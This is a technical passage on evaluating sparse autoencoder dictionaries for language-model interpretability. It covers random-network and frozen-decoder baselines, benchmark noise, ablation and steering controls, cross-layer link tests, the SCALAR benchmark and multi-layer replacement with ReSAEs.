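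The restrictions also let decoder directions align partly with model features. A soft-frozen decoder direction can be 0.8r + 0.6m, where r is its random start and m is any unit vector perpendicular to r. If training aligns m with a model feature, the decoder direction has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, about 29 times the typical value for random vectors in this space. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary has almost no chance of aligning closely with an arbitrary feature. That is correct for a cosine of 0.8, but partial alignment may be enough to edit the network's behaviour.

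An encoder trained with a frozen decoder can also learn when each feature should be active. Sparse probing and automatic descriptions use only the feature activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shows how little these two evaluations depend on the decoder by shuffling the decoder directions of a published Gemma Scope dictionary, so that every feature writes the wrong direction. He also tests a dictionary with entirely random weights and about the same L0.

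| Dictionary | Probing, five features | Interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling had no measurable effect on the first two scores, but it sharply lowered the causal editing score. The fully random dictionary did worse than the original on all three. Its probing score was still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a researcher who didn't know this baseline could mistake it for a weak but meaningful dictionary.

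Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, and not as a verdict on the method.

### Noise in the scores

Small differences between a dictionary and its baseline may also be noise. Chanin evaluated the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. If the five scores have standard deviation s, the scores of two dictionaries evaluated once each must differ by at least about 3.9s for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

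For one-feature probing this threshold is 0.035, which is larger than the 0.029 gap between the fully trained and frozen-decoder dictionaries above. It falls to 0.012 with five features, and to 0.004 with one feature in a version of the test that has 113 classification tasks instead of 5. Retraining the dictionary adds more variation. In the frozen-decoder study, the ordinary dictionary's one-feature score had a standard deviation of 0.026 across three seeds, compared with 0.009 in the repeated evaluations.

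To test whether benchmarks can guide ordinary design choices, Chanin trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka dictionary with three seeds each. The differences between variants clearly exceeded chance on only 7 of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. On several other metrics, a different variant scored best for each seed.

Two benchmarks failed in a more basic way. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few features can stop a classifier from relying on, say, gender when it predicts a profession. On artificial data, a dictionary with exactly the right features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting features harms the classifier for one category more than the classifiers for related categories. With 500 features deleted, the score fell as the dictionary trained. Chanin recommends avoiding both benchmarks.

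### Running both baselines on adjacent layers

Heap and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each layer and did not match features across layers. Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders or transcoders. Neither group's scores therefore give an expected rate of false connections between layers, but researchers can measure that rate with the same baselines.

For the random-network baseline:

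1. Replace the network's weights with noise of the same mean and variance, once with the trained embeddings and once without.
2. Run the same text through each network and record the activations at layers l and l+1.
3. Train dictionaries on both layers with the settings used for the trained network, and apply the same matching rule.
4. Compare the match rates separately for single-token features and for features with higher entropy.

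The random layer may add a shorter vector to the stream than the trained layer does, which would make more features persist. Rescaling its output to match the average length of the trained layer's output reduces this problem.

Testing whether one layer creates a feature requires a narrower version of the random-model comparison. The researcher keeps the network intact up to layer l and randomises only the layer between the two dictionaries. Features that then appear new at l+1 can't come from learned computation in that layer.

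The choice of random weights determines what the random-dictionary baseline can detect. If both layers have the same frozen decoder, every feature matches perfectly by construction. If the frozen decoders are independent, almost no features can match by direction, so the comparison has to use activations. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting both activation agreement and decoder matches, with the chance level for each.

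Applying the same frozen encoder to both layers shows how much of their agreement comes from the stream alone. Suppose that, along a random encoder vector e, the layer's addition has a standard deviation 30% as large as the stream's and is uncorrelated with the stream. The scores e·h(l) and e·h(l+1) then have a correlation of 1/√(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.96, even though e has no special role in the network. The sparsity rule would lower the correlation between the final activations, but a high correlation is still weak evidence that a direction is a model feature.

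Ordinary dictionaries can have a similar problem if they start from the same random weights and train too briefly. In one run, Korznikov and colleagues found that explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions were still close to their starting points. If a feature keeps a cosine of 0.9 with its start at both layers, the two versions have a cosine of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other, even if what they learned is unrelated. Independent starts can instead make similarity look too low. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that similarity between seeds can stay within 1.5% of chance even after reconstruction appears to have converged.

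A researcher can freeze a crosscoder's decoder directions at random values at each layer but let training set their lengths. If this version assigns as many features to both layers as the ordinary crosscoder, the count of shared features is not evidence that the layers share learned variables.

Suppose 48% of features match between two layers of the trained network. If 45% also matched in the random network, the 48% would be weak evidence of learned continuity. If only 10% matched, text and architecture would leave most of the 48% unexplained. The two rates describe different sets of features, so we can't tell which matches are genuine by subtracting one from the other.

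To assess a particular feature, a researcher can look for dictionary features in the random network that are active on the same tokens. If "evidence in court" has equally good counterparts at both random layers, its persistence across the two layers doesn't require a learned legal concept. Finding the same pair of features, linked just as strongly, after randomising a layer would count directly against the claim that the layer turns "evidence" into "evidence in court".

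## Testing features and connections by intervention

Researchers can test whether the network uses a dictionary feature by changing the feature's contribution while the network runs and measuring the effect on later activations or the output. The result depends on the size of the change and what else it disturbs, so every intervention needs controls.

### Removing or adding one feature

To ablate feature j, meaning to remove it, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the activation and lets the network run on:

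h′ = h − z(j)·d(j)

To steer with the feature, the researcher adds its decoder direction at a chosen strength s:

h′ = h + s·d(j)

Researchers usually measure an intervention's effect as the change in the network's loss or in a token's logit, the score that the network turns into that token's probability.

Both formulas start from the original activation h, which equals the reconstruction plus the reconstruction error. Subtracting feature j from h keeps the error, while passing on the reconstruction without feature j removes both. Suppose the full reconstruction raises the loss by 0.40, and the reconstruction without feature j raises it by 0.42. If we compared the latter with the intact network, we would attribute the whole 0.42 to the feature, although most of it comes from removing the error. Comparing the two reconstructions gives 0.02, but this is the feature's effect in a network already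 damaged by the loss of the error term.

The error can also contain information that the network depends on. In one experiment on subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers. Performance fell to 0.13 on a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance. Restoring the normal activations of as few as three features in layers 16 to 21 brought performance back, so later layers had apparently been using the errors to compute those features.

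The first control is to remove other features from the same dictionary that have about the same activation. If all decoder directions have length 1, removing features with equal activations subtracts vectors of equal length. Otherwise, the researcher has to match the product of activation and decoder norm.

The second control, used mainly for steering, is to add random vectors of the same length. Most language models rescale the stream to a standard length before each sublayer, so adding any long vector shrinks the original content. If the stream has length 100 and the added vector is perpendicular and equally long, rescaling reduces the original content to 71% of its former size. A random vector of that length causes the same shrinkage, so only an effect beyond the random vector's can be due to the feature's direction.

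Random directions are a weak baseline for steering because they barely overlap with the directions the network uses. Steering with other decoder directions from the same dictionary is a stricter test. Measuring unrelated outputs also helps, since adding a "blue" feature should affect predictions about colour more than predictions about grammar.

### What a large effect leaves open

The composite feature "blue circle" would pass both controls in a network that uses only "blue" and "circle". Removing it from the activation for a blue circle deletes both variables, which could do more damage than removing either one. Removing a random vector of the same length would have very little effect.

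A better test compares the composite direction w with its parts. Steering with w at strength s adds 0.71s of "blue" and 0.71s of "circle". If later layers use the two variables independently, the effect of w should be close to the sum of the effects of adding those amounts separately. A larger effect would be some evidence that the network uses the combination, although other nonlinear steps could also produce a larger effect.

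Ablating a feature can also cause damage by breaking the cancellation between features that jointly rebuild a dominant direction. A small effect is ambiguous too, because other parts of the network may compensate or the test prompts may not require the variable.

### Single-token features at every layer

The largest recent test of this kind is the 2026 study by Cho and colleagues, who removed features for single tokens across the full depth of five models. Removing the feature for a word should lower that word's logit. The researchers selected features whose decoder direction pointed clearly towards one token's embedding, then subtracted their contributions wherever they were active in 4,096 passages. For each feature, they also removed five others with similar activations and measured the same token's logit.

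The effect was statistically significant at 178 of 208 layers. Two further measurements in the table use the logit lens, which applies the network's output step to an intermediate activation to see which tokens score highest. The fourth column counts the layers where removing features changed the logit-lens result at some later layer. The last column gives the share of features whose token stayed within about twice its original rank at the layer where the researchers removed the feature.

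| Model | Dictionaries | Layers with a lower logit | Layers with a later effect | Rank largely kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
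| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

Many of the significant effects were tiny. With Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, the median change in logit was −0.0024, which lowers the odds of the token by about 0.2%, compared with a median of −0.00006 for the control features. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median change was −0.37, which lowers the odds by about 31%.

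Cho and colleagues call the Llama Scope features "locally redundant" because the token's rank hardly changed. But Llama 3.1 8B had the largest median drop in the final logit. The features are therefore redundant only when measured by rank at their own layer, and the network's output still depends on them.

The selection method creates another problem, because subtracting any vector that points towards a token's embedding might lower that token's logit, whatever the feature does in the network. The researchers therefore compared single-token features with the other features whose directions were closest to the same embedding. At layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, the average change was −0.475 for single-token features and −0.035 for these controls. At layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were −1.908 and −1.318, so the controls had over two thirds of the effect. Single-token features had a significantly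 larger effect than the controls in eight of the nine layers tested, but close matches were scarce. In Llama, a control's cosine with the embedding typically differed by about 0.5 from that of its matched feature.

### Depth and the choice of dictionary

In the Gemma 2 models, removing a single-token feature damaged the output more when the feature was in a later layer. With Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, the average change in logit grew from −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to −0.262 in the last. But removing features at early layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed as removing them at late layers. Part of that difference may arise because a layer in the first quarter of a 26-layer model has about nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter.

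Cho and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B do not show the rise with depth that they present as a general finding. The average change was largest at layer 1 (−1.83), mostly between −0.4 and −1.0 through the middle of the network, and only −0.11 at layer 30.

Within the same model, the effect of removing a token's feature also depended on the dictionary. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing the Gemma Scope feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 0.38, while removing the BatchTopK feature lowered it by 2.72. Across 627 pairs of features for the same token at the same layer, removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for Gemma Scope.

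Cho and colleagues tested whether the sparsity rule explains the difference between families by comparing TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries of equal width at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. This time the JumpReLU features did more damage, lowering the rank by 311 places compared with 200 for TopK. Gemma Scope also uses JumpReLU, so they conclude that the sparsity rule alone cannot explain the difference, and that other parts of the training recipe probably matter.

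That reversal may depend on the measure. At an L0 of about 25, the average change in logit was −0.152 for TopK and −0.039 for JumpReLU, so TopK again had the larger effect. The TopK effect also shrank to −0.036 when k rose to 100, while the JumpReLU effect barely changed with L0. A variable may therefore seem to become more important from one layer to the next only because the second layer's dictionary has a different kind of feature or a different L0.

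### Training a dictionary on the network's output

Ablation tests a dictionary after training, but the intervention can also be part of the training. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the activation with its reconstruction, ran the rest of the network, and penalised the change in its predictions:

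loss = KL divergence between the new and original predictions + λ·(z(1) + … + z(M))

The network's weights stay fixed. This loss has no term for reconstructing the activation, so it doesn't train the dictionary to represent information that doesn't affect the output.

On the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary dictionary needed an L0 of 69.4 to keep the increase in the network's loss to 0.145. An end-to-end dictionary needed an L0 of 27.5 for an increase of 0.144. At equal L0, end-to-end dictionaries increased the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary ones, but they took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

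The end-to-end dictionary led to similar final predictions but reconstructed the activations at later layers much worse, so the altered network may have computed those predictions differently. Braun and colleagues reduced this risk by adding the squared error at every later layer to the training loss. The resulting dictionary kept most of the advantage, with an L0 of 36.8 and a loss increase of 0.125, and its errors at later layers were close to those of an ordinary dictionary. Without the extra terms, the features were also not robust across random seeds. Work on adjacent layers needs these terms because the next layer's dictionary would otherwise receive activations unlike those it trained on.

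End-to-end training does not remove composites. The composite w reconstructs a blue circle exactly, so the KL divergence is zero and the L1 penalty still favours w. The method filters out directions that do not affect the output, but it can still combine directions that do.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) tests a version that uses less compute by training on reconstruction and adding the KL term only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens.

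### Testing a link between two layers

To test whether feature j at layer l affects feature i at layer l+1, a researcher can use the real layer between the two dictionaries:

1. Run the network normally and record the score a(i), the value that the second encoder computes before its sparsity rule.
2. Subtract z(j)·d(j) from the activation at layer l, keeping the reconstruction error.
3. Run the real layer on the altered activation.
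4. Encode the result with the second dictionary and record the change in a(i).

The score is more reliable than the final activation here because, with TopK, removing one feature can let another into the top k even if the second feature's score has not changed.

A change in the score shows that the link exists between the two dictionaries. It does not show that the layer computed anything, because the residual stream also carries the feature's direction past the layer. The change therefore has two parts:

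change in a(i) = −z(j)·[e(i)·d(j)] + e(i)·(change in the layer's output)

Here d(j) comes from the first dictionary and e(i) from the second. The first term is the part the stream carries forward, and the second is the part that goes through the layer's computation. Fillingham and colleagues split the derivative between two dictionaries around an MLP in the same way.

Suppose z(j) is 2, e(i)·d(j) is 0.5, and removing feature j lowers the score by 1.6. The stream accounts for 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 of that drop, and the layer accounts for the other 0.6. A researcher can confirm this by removing the feature from the stream while holding the layer's output at its original value, which should lower the score by exactly 1.0.

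This split would expose the false links in the earlier examples, from "short" to "starts with S" and from "blue" to "blue circle". In both cases the layer added nothing, so removing the upstream feature changes the score only through the stream.

A large second term does not prove that the layer creates a new variable, because the layer may only be writing more of "blue" when "blue" is already present. Applying the second dictionary's encoder to the activation before the layer helps to tell these cases apart. If feature i is already active there on the same tokens, the layer is strengthening or passing along an existing variable. If it is inactive there, the layer may have computed it or may have rotated an existing variable into a new direction. The layer also rescales its input, so removing almost anything will change its output a little, and the second term needs the same matched controls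 as any other ablation.

### The SCALAR benchmark

Testing links one at a time does not show how many of them matter. Fillingham and colleagues designed the SCALAR benchmark to measure how many connections between two dictionaries are needed to preserve the network's predictions. It has four steps:

1. **Score the connections.** Estimate how strongly each upstream feature affects each downstream feature.
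2. **Cut the connections.** Keep only the n strongest and remove the others.
3. **Draw a curve.** Measure the KL divergence between the original predictions and those of the cut-down version, and repeat for many values of n.
4. **Measure the area under the curve.** A smaller area is better, because it means that fewer connections preserve the predictions.

For the first step, the researchers decode the upstream features, run the original network's computation between the two dictionaries, and encode the result. They score each connection with integrated gradients, which average the derivative along a straight line from zero to the actual activation and multiply it by that activation. For example, if a downstream feature equals max(0, z − 1) and the upstream activation z is 3, the feature's value is 2. Multiplying the derivative at z = 3 by the activation overstates this as 3. The derivative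 is 1 along only two thirds of the line, so the average gives (2/3) × 3 = 2.

In the second step, the researchers do a separate run for each downstream feature. In each run, they set every upstream feature not connected to that downstream feature to zero, and keep only the downstream feature's activation.

SCALAR discards the reconstruction error, so its score depends on both how few connections matter and how well the dictionaries reconstruct the activations. The area under the curve also gives little weight to small diagrams. The curve runs from 1 to 262,144 connections on a linear scale, so the first thousand connections, which include any diagram a person could read, make up only 0.4% of its width.

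### TopK, Jacobian and Staircase dictionaries compared

Fillingham and colleagues used the benchmark mainly on a four-layer toy transformer. They compared TopK dictionaries with Jacobian dictionaries, which penalise connections during training, and Staircase dictionaries, which reuse earlier layers' features. The absolute score is the area, and the relative score is the area divided by the number of possible connections. The table gives the reduction compared with TopK, so a negative number means TopK did better. "MLP block" means the MLP together with the residual stream that bypasses it.

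| Comparison with TopK | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, MLP alone | −602.2% | 24.5% | 9.6% | −14.1% | 8.54% |
| Staircase, MLP block, relative | 77.8% | 49.2% | 46.5% | 45.1% | 59.67% |
| Staircase, MLP block, absolute | 55.5% | −1.5% | −7.4% | −10.3% | 19.24% |
| Staircase, whole layer, relative | 53.5% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 88.8% | 63.15% |
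| Staircase, whole layer, absolute | 7.0% | −64.5% | −107.4% | −125.5% | −29.46% |

The reported totals appear to contain an arithmetic error. The published scores are in units of 10,000 for the first two layers and 100,000 for the last two, and adding the printed numbers without converting them gives exactly the totals above. After conversion to the same unit, the relative gain for Staircase dictionaries is 51.7% instead of 59.67% for the MLP block, and 72.0% instead of 63.15% for the whole layer. The absolute results are a gain of 3.1% and a loss of 63.8%. The Jacobian gain falls from 8.54% to 1.1%.

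Jacobian dictionaries did worse than TopK at the first and last layers, even though the researchers tried 12 penalty weights at each layer and reported the best result. Both scores at layer 0 were very small, so the reversal there is less dramatic than it looks.

The absolute and relative scores for Staircase dictionaries conflict because Staircase pairs have more possible connections than TopK pairs. Each TopK pair has 512 × 512, or 262,144, possible connections. A Staircase pair has twice as many around an MLP block, and 2, 6, 12 and 20 times as many across the four whole layers. The researchers measured every curve over 262,144 connections, then divided the Staircase areas by the larger totals. At the last layer, a Staircase pair with the same curve as TopK would have a relative gain of 95%. The actual gain was 88.8%, which corresponds to an area more than twice that of TopK. The Staircase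 dictionaries preserved predictions better than TopK with the same number of connections only at layer 0.

Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that either score can mislead. Adding inactive features improves the relative score, while the absolute score can favour small dictionaries with dense connections. Someone who wants a readable diagram needs to know how many links to keep, and the absolute score is closer to measuring that. They tested MLP blocks at three layers of GPT-2 small, on only three prompts. Staircase dictionaries gained 38.7% on the relative score but lost 22.6% on the absolute score.

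A sparser graph is also not necessarily more accurate. To separate sparsity from reconstruction, the researchers repeated the Jacobian test but compared each cut-down set of dictionary connections with the full set instead of the original network. At layer 2, dictionaries trained with the strongest penalty scored 91% lower than TopK on this test. Their ordinary SCALAR score, which compares them with the network, was 2.6 times as high as TopK's. The heavily penalised dictionaries needed few connections to reproduce their own behaviour but described the network poorly.

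Even a good score on the ordinary benchmark would not show that a graph includes every connection the network uses. A graph that has lost a link because both dictionaries absorbed the same feature can still preserve the predictions. The network may also use many connections, in which case a sparse graph leaves some out.

### Replacing several layers at once

A study of several layers often replaces all their activations with reconstructions in the same run. The damage can differ from the sum of the damage at each layer, and Poduval and colleagues call the difference overinteraction:

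overinteraction = increase in loss with all layers replaced − sum of the increases with each layer replaced alone

Suppose replacing layer A raises the loss by 0.30 and replacing layer B raises it by 0.20. If replacing both raises it by 0.65, overinteraction is 0.65 − (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.15, and the errors make each other worse. If replacing both raises it by only 0.35, overinteraction is −0.15. This can happen when both dictionaries miss the same variable, since losing it a second time does no further harm. A value near zero means that the two increases in loss add up, however large they are.

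Poduval and colleagues used this measure to compare ordinary dictionaries with ReSAEs, which are trained on the part of an activation not predicted from the previous chosen layer. They tested two kinds of replacement. In clean replacement, each dictionary receives the activation from an unmodified run. In sequential replacement, each dictionary receives the activation produced after the earlier replacements, as in a real intervention on several layers.

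In a test on Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs and ordinary dictionaries each replaced four layers, with k between 40 and 320. Under clean replacement, ReSAEs did less damage than ordinary dictionaries at every k, and at k = 320 they raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398. Under sequential replacement, ordinary dictionaries did better at the lowest values of k, and ReSAEs did better only at k = 160 and 320.

The clean result is less informative than it seems. If the reconstruction replaces the stream at every token position, the last replacement overwrites the effects of all the earlier ones, so the test measures only the reconstruction at the last of the four layers. An ordinary dictionary builds that reconstruction from about k active features, while a ReSAE can use about 4k because it sums the contributions of all four dictionaries. A fairer clean test would compare the two at the same total number of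 active features.

Sequential replacement is closer to the problem that ReSAEs address. If an earlier reconstruction has an error and the network carries it forward roughly as the fitted affine map predicts, the ReSAE subtracts a prediction containing the same error. The error cancels, and the next dictionary receives an input like those it was trained on, whereas an ordinary dictionary receives the full altered activation. The error still carries over into the ReSAE's later reconstruction. Poduval and colleagues suggest that when k is too small, the chain cannot recover what an earlier dictionary left out.

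Ordinary dictionaries had large negative overinteraction on Pythia, especially at low k, while ReSAEs were much closer to zero from k = 80 upwards. This makes the joint effect of ReSAEs easier to predict from single-layer tests. But at k = 80, ReSAEs had not yet overtaken ordinary dictionaries under sequential replacement, even though their damage was more additive.

ReSAEs had a clearer advantage on Gemma 2 9B. At k = 160, with five to seven layers replaced in most runs and four at the widest spacing, they raised the loss less than ordinary dictionaries did under both sequential and clean replacement. Under sequential replacement, the increase was 0.74 to 1.09 for ReSAEs and 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary dictionaries. Under clean replacement, it was only 0.03 to 0.06 for ReSAEs. Dictionaries can therefore raise the loss very little when each one receives clean activations, but raise it substantially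 when researchers use them together.
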